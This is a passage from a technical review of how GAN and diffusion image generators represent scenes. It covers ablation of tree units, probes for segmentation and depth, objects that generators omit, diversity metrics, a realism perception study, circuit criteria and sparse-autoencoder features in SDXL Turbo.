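After ablation, the later layers compute the picture from the remaining 492 units in layer 4, so those units must determine every window that appears where the tree was. If the generator encodes the hidden wall, this information should be at the positions on the 8×8 grid that the tree covered, whereas if the later layers fill the gap, it should come from the positions around the tree.

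An experimenter could ablate the tree units and replace the other 492 values at those positions with values from a tree-covered part of a different church picture. If the same window still appears, the later layers must have generated it from the surroundings. If the window changes to the one that ablation reveals in the other picture, the values at the covered positions encoded its details.

Large trees would allow a second check. The layers after layer 4 can carry information across at most about 62 pixels, so they cannot use a visible wall to fill a spot farther away than that. A well-formed window in the middle of a very large gap would have to come from values at or near the covered positions.

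Even then, the intact generator might represent the wall in layer 4 but lose it soon afterwards. To find out, one could train a probe to recognise visible windows from the values in a later layer, then apply it to tree-covered positions in intact pictures. If that layer still represents the wall, the probe's predictions should match the windows that ablation reveals. They should also be more accurate than guesses from the visible surroundings alone, since church windows often stand in regular rows, which makes hidden ones easier to predict. Bau and colleagues report none of these tests, so the revealed walls only suggest that the generator represents a hidden scene.

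### Outlines of objects and their parts

A picture gives only a colour for each pixel and doesn't mark where a car's door ends and its wheel begins. Several studies have tested whether a generator's internal values make such boundaries easy to recover. In *DatasetGAN*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021) used StyleGAN generators that each produce one kind of picture, such as cars or bedrooms. They enlarged all the feature maps to the size of the picture and stacked them, which gave each pixel a list of 5,056 numbers. One person then outlined the parts in a few generated pictures. With the generator's weights fixed, ten small three-layer classifiers learned to predict a pixel's part from its list, and each pixel received the label predicted by the most classifiers.

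The classifiers could now label any picture the generator made. Zhang and colleagues produced 10,000 labelled pictures, discarded the 10% on which the classifiers disagreed most, and used the rest to train an ordinary segmentation network, which they tested on real photographs. For comparison, they trained the same type of network in two other ways. One began with a network trained on a large labelled collection and adjusted its last layer on the few labelled pictures. The other, a semi-supervised method, also used the unlabelled photographs from StyleGAN's training set. The scores are the average IoU over all part classes, in per cent.

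| Test photographs | Part classes | Labelled pictures | Adjusted last layer | Semi-supervised | DatasetGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 12 | 16 | 24.9 | 28.7 | 45.6 |
| Faces | 34 | 16 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 53.5 |
| Birds | 11 | 30 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| Cats | 16 | 30 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| Bedrooms | 19 | 40 | 22.5 | 30.2 | 36.8 |

On cars, the method scored 33.9 with a single labelled picture, and with 25 it did about as well as a network trained on 2,600 labelled photographs. This suggests that the generator encodes a part such as a headlight in a similar way from one car to the next, since labels for one car would otherwise help little with the others.

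But the scores measure a segmentation network's performance on photographs, so they also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. For example, the generated birds often had blurred or missing legs, which left few leg labels to learn from. The classifiers are also larger, and have more training data, than the number of pictures suggests. With 5,056 inputs, even a first layer of only 100 units would need more than 500,000 weights. A labelled face of 1024×1024 pixels supplies about a million training examples, although neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. Because the lists include values from the last layers, which are close to the final colours, a classifier may find some boundaries by following edges in the picture.

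Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Labels4Free*, separated objects from backgrounds without any labelled pictures. They trained a small network to turn StyleGAN2's feature maps into a mask M, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. They then used the mask to paste the object onto a background made from a different latent vector:

$$I = M \cdot G(w) + (1 - M) \cdot G_{bg}(w')$$

Here G is the original generator and G_bg is a copy altered to produce only backgrounds. A discriminator compared the combined pictures with real ones. A mask that cuts off an ear produces a face without that ear, and a mask that includes some of the old background leaves a visible seam. Masks that follow the object's outline therefore score better. A mask that keeps the entire original picture would also look real, so Abdal and colleagues added penalties against such trivial solutions.

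Abdal and colleagues tested the masks on 1,000 generated faces, using a network trained on labelled faces as the reference. The intersection over union (IoU) was 0.87 for the face region and 0.94 for the background. PSeg, an earlier method that also needs no labels, scored 0.52 and 0.82. These figures apply to latent vectors close to the average, which give cleaner pictures. Without that restriction, the IoU for the face region fell to 0.75. Some of the disagreement may come from the reference network, which they found made mistakes on poorer pictures.

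Abdal and colleagues made the altered copy by setting all the channels in the generator's first layer to zero, which removed the object and left an approximate background. Like the walls behind the church trees, this background is ambiguous, since the later layers may produce a generic background whenever the object's signal is missing. Object and background are also not fully independent in StyleGAN2's pictures. Training failed when Abdal and colleagues started from the discriminator that had trained the generator, and they suspect that it detected lighting, shadows and reflections that no longer matched.

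Similar results exist for other GANs. *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models* (2020) used latent directions in GANs trained on ImageNet to distinguish object from background pixels. *Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models* (2021) also separated objects from backgrounds without labels, using generators not trained for segmentation.

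### Depth, surfaces and light

A scene has three-dimensional properties as well as flat outlines. A depth map gives the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, and a map of surface normals gives the direction each surface faces. Albedo is a surface's own colour, and shading is the amount of light that reaches it. Multiplying the two gives roughly the colour in the picture, so a wall with an albedo of 0.8 under shading of 0.5 appears as 0.4.

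Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, looked for a way to make a StyleGAN generator of bedrooms output such maps in place of ordinary pictures. They left its weights unchanged and searched for one fixed offset for each type of map. For depth, the offset d should satisfy

$$G(w^+ + d) \approx P(G(w^+))$$

where w⁺ is the set of w lists that the generator's layers receive, and P is an existing network that estimates depth from a picture. The same offset has to work for every bedroom. The search used about 2,000 generated scenes, though 200 were often enough, and took less than two minutes on one graphics processor.

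The researchers had no true depth or surface-normal maps for generated rooms, so they measured StyleGAN's errors against maps from reference networks, ZoeDepth for depth and Omnidata-v2 for surface normals. They scored several other trained estimators the same way.

| Source of the map | Error in normals | Error in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Omnidata-v2 | reference | 0.124 |
| Omnidata-v1 | 0.050 | 0.128 |
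| Cross-task consistency model | 0.050 | 0.139 |
| StyleGAN with an offset | 0.083 | 0.102 |

StyleGAN's lead in depth doesn't show that its maps are more accurate than those of the other models. Bhattad and colleagues fitted the offset to ZoeDepth's maps and then measured the error against those same maps. If ZoeDepth places every back wall slightly too far away, an offset that copies the mistake gets a better score than a model that avoids it. StyleGAN's surface normals had the same advantage and were still clearly worse than the other models'.

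Offsets for individual objects also worked well. For beds, pillows, lamps, windows and paintings, their average IoU with a reference segmentation network was 82.0%, compared with 87.7% for DPT, a large network trained for such tasks. StyleGAN sometimes marked lamps that the reference network had missed, and these would count as errors in this comparison.

The results for albedo and shading are harder to attribute to copying. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the two offsets separately, and they did not optimize either one so that the maps would multiply to give the picture. Still, in their examples, multiplying StyleGAN's two maps gave a closer match to the original picture than multiplying the reference method's maps.

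They also changed the lighting of 214 generated rooms in 16 ways, using further latent offsets. Lighting doesn't affect which way a surface faces, so the normals should not change. The normals from the trained estimators changed by 8 degrees on average and by up to 14 degrees, while StyleGAN's stayed more consistent. This suggests that lighting and geometry are largely separate in StyleGAN's latent space. But stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since a map that had the same normal everywhere would be perfectly stable.

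Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, recovered the same four kinds of map by adding a few trainable weights to a generator. In StyleGAN, they changed the step that computes the styles from w. If that step multiplies w by a matrix A, their low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$s = (A + UV)\,w + b$$

If A is a 512 by 512 matrix, it has 262,144 weights. With a rank of 8, U has 8 columns and V has 8 rows, so together they add only 8,192 weights. The adapters for StyleGAN2 had about 140,000 weights, or 0.57% of the generator. Du and colleagues trained a separate set of adapters for each kind of map, again with existing networks supplying the targets.

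An adapter can do more than an offset because its effect depends on the picture. It changes the styles by UVw, whereas adding an offset d to w changes them by Ad, which is the same for every picture. As one would expect, the adapters gave better surface normals than Bhattad and colleagues' offsets on the same 500 generated pictures.

The table compares the adapters' maps with those of the reference networks for five generators. VQGAN builds a picture piece by piece, unlike an ordinary GAN generator.

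| Generator | Pictures | Mean error in normals | Pixels with depth within a factor of 1.25 | Albedo error | Shading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Faces | 20.0° | 62% | 0.035 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 16.9° | 91% | 0.028 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 15.3° | 94% | 0.029 | 0.0125 |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 13.9° | 67% | 0.027 | 0.0074 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 24.1° | 38% | 0.107 | 0.0119 |

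Du and colleagues argue that better generators encode these properties more accurately. Among the three face generators, FID falls from 9.6 for VQGAN to 3.62 for StyleGAN2 and 2.19 for StyleGAN-XL, and the errors in normals and depth fall with it. But three generators with different architectures are a small sample, and the shading error rises as FID falls. The shading error may not be reliable, since Du and colleagues count the shading maps for ImageNet as a failure even though those maps have a lower error than StyleGAN-XL's shading maps for faces. They attribute the failures on ImageNet to the poor quality of the generated pictures.

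StyleGAN's architecture makes both methods more informative. It applies styles uniformly across the picture, so neither an offset nor an adapter can directly place a bed on the left. If the depth map shows a bed exactly where the picture does, the position must come from the generator's own feature maps. DatasetGAN's classifiers are less constrained, because they receive the values at each pixel and can combine them in any way that fits the labels.

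### What a successful probe can miss

A probe can compute a property that the generator never uses. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above a bedroom floor and points horizontally, with a focal length of 256 pixels. The depth of a point on the floor is 256 × 1.5 metres divided by the number of pixels between that point and the horizon, so a point 64 pixels below the horizon is 6 metres away and one 128 pixels below it is 3 metres away. A generator has internal values that depend on height in the picture, and it may also have units for floors. A probe could use these to produce a good depth map of the floor even if the generator had never computed a distance.

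One control is to apply the same probe to a network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, the network's training cannot explain its success. Du and colleagues ran this control on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and recovered only poor surface normals. They did not report it for their GANs, nor did Zhang and colleagues or Bhattad and colleagues for theirs. The control is also easy to pass when the adapters make up less than 1% of the network. A random network has never learned to produce a coherent picture, so such small changes probably would not make it produce any map.

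As their control, Bhattad and colleagues instead searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture. The search failed, which shows that an offset can't make StyleGAN perform every kind of image processing. But the swap requires moving content across the picture, which uniform styles are bad at, whereas a depth map leaves everything in place. A stricter control would give each class of object an arbitrary grey value, unrelated to distance, and train an offset or adapter to draw that map. If the arbitrary map were as easy to obtain as the depth map, success with depth would show only that the generator separates classes of object.

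Another control is to keep the probe small. Bhattad and colleagues' offset is the smallest of these probes, with at most 512 numbers for each layer. Du and colleagues varied the rank of their adapters, again only on Stable Diffusion, and found that a rank of 8 gave the best normals but a rank of 2 still gave good ones. They also compared the adapters with linear probes, which predict the normals from a weighted sum of the values in one layer.

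| Labelled pictures | Linear probe | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1° | 27.7° |
| 1,000 | 28.5° | 22.2° |
| 4,000 | 28.5° | 20.3° |
| 16,000 | 28.2° | 21.3° |

Du and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the information is spread over many layers, so a probe of one layer misses most of it. But the adapters may instead learn part of the task from the labels. With 250 labelled pictures, the two methods differ by only 1.4 degrees, and most of the adapters' advantage appears as the number of labels grows. More labels could also help the adapters find information already in the generator, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

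A network may represent a property even if a linear probe recovers it poorly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which studied sparse autoencoders and tested them on vision models, argues that networks also represent useful features in forms that a linear readout can't recover. Limiting a probe's size therefore reduces the risk of false discoveries but increases the risk of missing a property that the network represents.

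The most direct control is to change the probed property inside the generator and see whether the picture changes to match. Suppose a probe finds depth along some direction in a layer. An experimenter could shift the layer's values at a bed's position along that direction, towards greater depth, and then run the remaining layers. If the generator uses depth, the bed should become smaller and move up towards the horizon, and nearer furniture might cover part of it. If only the colours change, the direction probably represents something that is only correlated with depth.

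Zhang and colleagues, Bhattad and colleagues, and Du and colleagues report no such experiment. Adding an offset is an intervention, but it makes the generator produce a depth map instead of a picture of the bedroom, so it can't show how depth information affects an ordinary picture. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how generators use the information the researchers recovered.

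The same kind of intervention could test for the hidden church walls. An experimenter could find a direction that a probe classifies as "window", add it at a position behind a tree, and leave the tree units on. The tree should still cover that spot in the picture. If ablating the tree units then reveals a window that was not there before the addition, the generator can carry information about a window hidden behind a tree.

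## Which objects do generators leave out, and why do the pictures still convince?

Some photographs of churches show people, parked cars or fences. A Progressive GAN trained on church photographs draws much less of all three than the photographs contain, yet its pictures don't look as if anything is missing. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) looks for these omissions by comparing the objects in large collections of generated and real images, and by trying to make generators reproduce individual photographs that contain the missing objects.

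### Comparing the areas of objects

The researchers ran a segmentation model on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images and measured the area of each object class in every image. A generator underproduces a class if the class's average area is much smaller in the generated images than in the real ones. The bedroom version of Progressive GAN underproduced people, cushions, carpets and lamps. The kitchen version underproduced chairs and extractor hoods, and the living-room version underproduced coffee tables and ottomans.

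Bau and colleagues summarised all the differences in one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD). It uses the formula for FID, but with object areas in place of values from inside a classifier:

$$\text{FSD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ_g and μ_t list the average area of each class in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t describe how those areas vary together.

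| Compared with real bedroom photographs | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, an earlier GAN with a Wasserstein loss | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real photographs | 5.57 |

The last row shows how much two samples of 10,000 photographs differ by chance, and even StyleGAN's score is well above that. WGAN-GP drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those right but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

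A generator can have a low FSD and still leave out a class. Suppose people appear in one photograph in 50 and cover 10% of it. Their average area is then 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the areas of different classes vary independently, leaving out people altogether adds 0.2² + 1.4² = 2.0 to the distance. Drawing every bed 1.5 percentage points too small adds more, 2.25, so the list of classes is more informative than the total.

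Rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions. Bau and colleagues point out that people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator neglects people rather than fountains. They leave the reason as an open question.

### Rebuilding a photograph from layer 4

If the segmentation model measures only a small area for people, the generator may be drawing none, or drawing them too badly for the model to recognise. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing an object that seemed to be missing from the generated pictures, and looked for the closest match the generator could make.

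Searching directly for a latent vector z that reproduces a picture works for DCGAN, which has five layers. The researchers also tried it on 100 pictures made by a Progressive GAN with 15 layers. Each picture had a z that would reproduce it exactly, but the search got stuck at poor matches. A network trained to predict z from the picture did only slightly better, as did a search that started from the network's prediction. If a person is missing from a reconstruction made in any of these ways, the method may have failed to find the right z, so the omission doesn't show that the generator can't draw the person.

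Bau and colleagues therefore split the generator into its early layers, g₁ to g_n, and the rest, G_f:

$$G(z) = G_f(g_n(\cdots g_1(z)))$$

They then searched for the values r that enter G_f, in this case the output of layer 4. The full generator G makes each of its pictures by passing some r to G_f, so if no r can make G_f draw a fence, no latent vector can make G draw one. But a good reconstruction from r may be a picture that G could never make, because layer 4 has 32,768 values and the 512 latent numbers can produce only a small part of the possible combinations.

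The search starts with a network E that estimates z from a picture. Bau and colleagues built E in pieces, training a small network to undo each layer separately, then joined the pieces and trained them together. The estimate z₀ = E(x) gives a first guess at r. The search then improves that guess by adding a small correction δ to the output of each early layer:

$$r = \delta_n + g_n(\cdots(\delta_2 + g_2(\delta_1 + g_1(z_0))))$$

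$$r^* = \arg\min_r \left(\ell(x, G_f(r)) + \lambda \sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2\right)$$

The first term, ℓ, measures the difference between the photograph x and its reconstruction, both in pixels and in a classifier's internal values. The second term penalises large corrections, which keeps r close to values that the early layers could produce.

Reconstructions of the generator's own pictures were more than 99% accurate. Bau and colleagues conclude that when this method fails to reproduce part of a photograph, the cause is probably the generator rather than the search. That inference is weaker than the 99% suggests, because E was trained only on generated pictures. Its first guess for a photograph of a crowd may be poor, and the penalty then makes the search less likely to move far from that guess. An r that produces a person might exist without the search finding it.

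### Objects disappear without a trace

In the reconstructed church photographs, a large human figure and the parallel bars of a fence were missing. The rest of the scene appeared as if they had never been there, though Bau and colleagues had expected that a generator might draw difficult objects as distortions or noise. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. The church generator sometimes kept a building's overall geometry but lost its architectural style.

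This suggests that generators succeed or fail at whole objects. If a generator only assembled local textures, we might expect it to draw a person as a smear of skin and cloth colours. The omission also can't be due to the architecture being unable to draw people, because a Progressive GAN trained on conference rooms had separate units for heads and bodies.

But some of the examples are weaker evidence than others. For two of the bedroom photographs, the researchers show G(E(x)), the full generator's picture from the estimated latent vector, without the search. If the generator never draws people, E was never trained on a picture of one, and the generator will turn any latent vector E returns into an ordinary bedroom. The picture would then almost certainly omit the person cleanly, however the generator represents objects. The reconstructions from layer 4 are a better test, because anything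 that resembles the missing figure, even a smear, would improve the match that the search is looking for.

The way GANs learn could also explain why they leave objects out instead of drawing them badly. A discriminator can easily reject a malformed person, so training may remove such figures whether or not the generator has anything like a concept of a person. Generators also fail in other ways, since the same kind of network contains units that cause visible defects.

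### Can a discriminator tell that something is missing?

In theory, training ends only when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, people included. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that this guarantee fails for discriminators of limited size. Imagine a generator that can produce only m different images, each drawn at random from the real distribution. No discriminator with p weights can score more than ε above guessing if

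$$m \geq \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The result holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−p) over the choice of images. The function applied to the discriminator's output in the loss must stay between −Δ and Δ and change at a rate of at most L_ϕ. The discriminator's output must also change at a rate of at most L as its weights change. The plain logarithm in the original GAN loss has no lower bound, so the theorem covers a modified version of it, as well as the Wasserstein loss. The constant c is unspecified, so the theorem describes how m grows but doesn't give a number of images for a particular network.

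The proof starts with one discriminator whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The probability that its average output over m images differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For N discriminators, the probability that at least one is off by more than ε is at most N times that bound, which is small once m is well above ln N/(2ε²). A network with p weights can represent a vast number of discriminators, but the logarithm of the number that differ noticeably grows only slightly faster than p. A number of images roughly proportional to p is therefore enough to fool them all. More training photographs don't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

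The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but not that training finds it. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for signs of such a solution with a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a batch of s generated pictures has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator can probably produce about s² distinct pictures. The researchers had a program select the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, then checked them by eye for duplicates.

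For a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, about 400 pictures were enough to find duplicates, which suggests the generator could produce at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000-plus photographs in its training set. The duplicates didn't closely match any training photograph, so the generator hadn't simply memorised them. Variety grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator, as the theory would suggest, before levelling off. The test was inconclusive for bedrooms, because the most similar pairs were corrupted pictures that shared a noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples, and the cleanest pairs didn't look alike.

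A GAN trained together with an encoder needed batches of about 1,000 faces before near-duplicates became likely, which implies around a million distinct faces. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that the encoder's training objective doesn't guarantee this variety, because it can be close to its optimum even when the generator has few distinct pictures.

Two later papers report more encouraging results. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that a discriminator designed for a specific family of generators can in principle prevent the loss of variety. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, proved that a set of discriminators can distinguish any two different distributions even if it contains only very simple networks. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues'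 theorem, because a difference in score can be greater than zero and still be too small to guide training.

Arora and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain why people disappear from church scenes. The generator in the theorem can repeat itself, but its images are a random sample of real ones, so if 2% of real photographs contain people, about 2% of its images do too.

### Is leaving people out cheaper than drawing them badly?

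The way the loss weighs different errors may better explain missing objects. Li and Malik discuss a result for the common version of the generator's loss, in which the generator maximises log D(G(z)). With a perfect discriminator, this is equivalent to minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence minus a bounded quantity. Reverse KL heavily penalises generating images that are improbable in the real distribution, but only mildly penalises leaving out probable ones.

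For example, suppose that 97.9% of real photographs show no people, 2% show people clearly and 0.1% show them distorted, perhaps by motion blur. One generator nearly always omits people, so 99.8% of its pictures show none, 0.1% show them clearly and 0.1% show them distorted. Another includes people as often as real photographs do but usually distorts them, so 97.9% of its pictures show none, 0.1% show them clearly and 2% show them distorted. The table gives the penalty for each generator.

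| Measure | People omitted | People drawn badly |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Forward KL (maximum likelihood) | 0.041 | 0.057 |

Reverse KL penalizes bad drawing about 3.5 times as heavily as omission. Forward KL, which corresponds to maximum-likelihood training, penalizes bad drawing only 1.4 times as heavily as omission, and its penalty for omission is more than twice that of reverse KL. A generator that can't draw people well would therefore achieve a lower loss by leaving them out, especially under reverse KL.

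Like the classic proof, this result assumes access to the true distribution of images. Li and Malik point out that a generator that makes any image outside the finite training set has an infinite or undefined reverse KL divergence from that set, so real training can't be minimising it. The argument also doesn't fit Progressive GAN, which mostly used a Wasserstein loss. A true Wasserstein distance depends on how much the generated images have to change to match the real ones, and a slightly malformed person might need less change than an empty pavement. The actual loss only approximates that distance, so the cause of the clean omissions in churches remains unknown.

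### Are newer GANs more varied?

Newer GANs leave out less. On StackedMNIST, the dataset with 1,000 combinations of digits, Huang and colleagues report that DCGAN produced 99 combinations, StyleGAN2 produced 940, and their own R3GAN produced all 1,000. For photographs, researchers often measure recall, the share of real images whose internal values in a vision network are close to those of at least one generated image. On faces at 256×256 pixels, R3GAN's recall was 0.49 and StyleGAN2's was 0.43. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, R3GAN reached 0.59, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models.

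At higher resolution, the gap to diffusion models in recall, which measures how much of the data's variety a generator covers, is also small for StyleGAN-XL but large for BigGAN-deep. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists recall on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels as 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, against 0.57 and 0.59 for two diffusion-type models. BigGAN-deep still had the highest precision of the four, at 0.87, which means that its pictures were the most likely to resemble real ones even though they covered the least of the data.

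Recall can overstate coverage, because one generated image may lie close to many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) corrects for this by pairing each real image with its own nearby generated image. If four similar real images surround a single generated image, an ordinary coverage score counts all four as covered, but pairing counts only one. The table shows the results for bedrooms. Its fourth column is 100% minus the second and third columns.

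| Generator | Real images paired | Near a generated image but unpaired | Not near any | Surplus generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 46.5% | 21.7% | 31.8% | 11.1% |
| Projected-GAN | 10.9% | 17.9% | 71.2% | 24.0% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 43.9% | 26.0% | 30.1% | 3.1% |
| ADMNet-dropout (diffusion) | 68.7% | 8.5% | 22.8% | 1.5% |

Surplus images are generated images that lie near real ones but have no real image left to pair with, which suggests that the generator makes too many pictures of the same kind. Slightly more photographs had a partner among StyleGAN's images than among DDPM's, so a GAN's images aren't always less varied than a diffusion model's. But both GANs had many more surplus images, and the best diffusion model did much better than either. On ImageNet, the average share of paired images was 52.7% for three GANs and 70.8% for six diffusion models.

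These scores can't identify missing objects. An unpaired bedroom image might show a person, an unusual wardrobe or an ordinary bed from an odd angle. Applying segmentation statistics to R3GAN or a diffusion model would show whether the improved coverage includes the missing people and furniture.

### Why don't viewers notice?

An omission is hard to see because no single picture is wrong. If 2% of real photographs contain people, a random set of 20 will have none about two thirds of the time, so 20 generated pictures without people aren't suspicious. The chance falls below 5% only with about 150 pictures. Li and Malik note that people can't remember enough images to compare the variety of two large collections. The quality of sample pictures is therefore a poor guide to how much of the data a generator has learned.

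Kallmayer and Võ (2024), in *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization*, studied what makes viewers accept an individual generated picture as real. They used 150 pictures from Progressive GANs and 150 photographs, divided equally among bedrooms, conference rooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. They took the generated pictures at random, without removing bad ones, but replaced any photograph that showed people, animals or added text. Otherwise, a person in a bedroom would have been a good sign that the picture was real.

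In the first experiment, 50 participants saw each picture for either 50 or 500 milliseconds, followed by scrambled images that interrupted further processing. They said whether the picture was real or generated and how confident they were. Kallmayer and Võ measured performance as the area under a curve plotting correct detections against false alarms, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The score was 0.60 after 50 milliseconds and 0.92 after 500. Participants therefore had trouble telling generated pictures from real ones at first glance, but half a second was usually enough.

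The participants then rated the realism of each generated picture from 1 to 6, with no time limit. In the second experiment, 44 other participants saw pictures for the same two durations and chose which of the five room types each showed.

The researchers compared the answers with two properties of the objects in each picture. An anchor object is usually large and stationary, and predicts which smaller objects are nearby and where, as a sink does for a toothbrush. A diagnostic object reveals the type of room. An object can be both. The researchers used a segmentation model to find the objects and scored them on each property using statistics from a large collection of labelled images. They then gave each picture the highest anchor score and the highest diagnostic score of any object in it.

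| Effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in | Judged real | Realism rating | Correct room type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor score | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Diagnostic score | no clear overall effect | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.53 |

The columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column. Pictures with stronger anchor objects looked more real at both durations, whether they were real or generated. Diagnostic objects helped participants identify the room, even in pictures that looked fake. Generated pictures with strong diagnostic objects were slightly less likely to pass as real.

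The difference is less sharp than the study's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of anchors on identifying the room runs from −0.49 to 0.52, so the effect could still be sizeable. Anchor scores accounted for only about 3% of the variation in realism ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Features from the late layers of trained vision networks predicted the ratings much better, which suggests that realism depends on many aspects of objects and their arrangement.

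The study also can't show that anchor objects make a picture look real. The segmentation model is more likely to find a bed if the generator has drawn it well, so a high anchor score may partly reflect the quality of the picture.

If anchors matter, they may help explain why omissions go unnoticed. A bedroom without a lamp, a cushion or a person still has its bed and its layout. This explanation doesn't fit every omission, since generators also underproduce wardrobes and coffee tables, and Kallmayer and Võ didn't study omissions. To test it directly, an experimenter could use ablation to remove an anchor object from some generated rooms and an equally large object of another kind from others, then ask new participants which rooms look real.

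## How complete are the mechanistic accounts of image generators?

Experiments on GANs have identified units, style channels and directions that add, remove or change objects, but they reveal little about how these parts work together. A fuller explanation would describe a circuit, meaning the internal components and connections that carry out one identifiable function. A circuit for church doors would contain the 20 door units that Bau and colleagues inserted, the earlier units that raise or lower their activations, and the later units that turn their signal into a frame and a threshold. The most complete attempts at such explanations are for other image generators, mainly diffusion models.

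### Four requirements for a circuit

A circuit is faithful if its components can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the network, complete if it leaves out nothing important, and minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. It should also let researchers predict the results of new interventions.

To measure faithfulness, researchers let the circuit's components work normally and replace the values of all the others, for instance with averages. Let m(S) be the amount of the behaviour that remains when only the components in S work normally. With C for the circuit, M for the whole network and ∅ for no components at all, a common score is

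$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose that doors cover 2.0% of the picture area in the intact generator, 0.1% when the researchers replace everything, and 1.6% when only a proposed circuit of 60 units works normally. The circuit restores 1.5 of the 1.9 percentage points lost, so its score is 1.5/1.9, or 0.79.

To test for completeness, the researchers do the reverse. They replace the 60 units and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If doors still cover 1.0% of the area, the other components retain 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of the behaviour, and the circuit is incomplete. A faithful circuit can fail this test because a generator may have two separate ways of drawing a door, and the circuit may contain only one of them.

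To test whether the circuit is minimal, the researchers remove its components one at a time and look for any whose removal changes nothing. Such a component may be superfluous, or it may have a duplicate inside the circuit. To tell which, they have to repeat the removal with other components already removed.

To test whether an account can predict a generator's behavior, researchers state the expected result of an intervention before they run it. The test is stronger if it uses new pictures and a judge who doesn't know which edit produced each one.

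By these standards, the church generator's 20 tree units are an incomplete set. When Bau and colleagues ablated them, the generator still produced 46.7% of the tree area using other components. The researchers did not report the opposite test, in which only the tree units would work normally.

### Switching features on and off in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is a diffusion model that makes pictures from text prompts, but it resembles a GAN more than most diffusion models do. According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), its training included adversarial distillation, and it needs only one to four steps per picture. With one step, it turns noise into a picture in a single pass.

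Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) looked for interpretable features in this network in *One-Step is Enough*. The network is a U-net, which shrinks its grids of values and then enlarges them. Eleven groups of layers, called transformer blocks, bring in the text prompt. The researchers ablated each block, inspected the pictures and chose the four blocks that seemed to matter most. For each of the four, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features, using pictures generated from 1.5 million prompts.

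Each autoencoder describes the update that its block adds to the network's values at every position of a 16×16 grid. To insert a feature, the researchers add its direction to the update in a chosen region:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,f_\rho$$

Here ΔD_ij is the normal update at position (i, j), f_ρ is the direction of feature ρ, and A_ij sets the strength of the edit at that position. Surkov and colleagues note that this edit resembles the insertions in GAN dissection, but uses a learned feature instead of single units.

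| Block | Part of the network | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Shrinking half | Overall composition |
| mid.0 | Middle | Unclear, with subtle effects |
| up.0.0 | Enlarging half | Local details |
| up.0.1 | Enlarging half | Colour, texture and style |

In a picture of a sloth wearing a tuxedo at a barbecue, suppressing one composition feature removed strings of lights from the background, and suppressing another removed umbrellas. Of the nine most active features in up.0.0, six had the effect Surkov and colleagues expected. Features in this block seemed to work only in a suitable context, and the researchers think these features often need related ones in the blocks before and after. Door units in a GAN likewise produce a door on a wall but not in the sky. A list of features can't explain this dependence because it leaves out the connections between them.

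In a larger test, the researchers generated 296 pairs of pictures covering nine categories of edit. The two pictures in each pair came from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as one asking for a bunny and one asking for a pig. The researchers took the features that differed most between the two pictures, transferred them from one to the other, and measured how much the picture changed and how well it matched the other prompt. For a given amount of change, sparse-autoencoder features gave a better match than single units in every category except deleting objects. In one deletion example, the object moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing.

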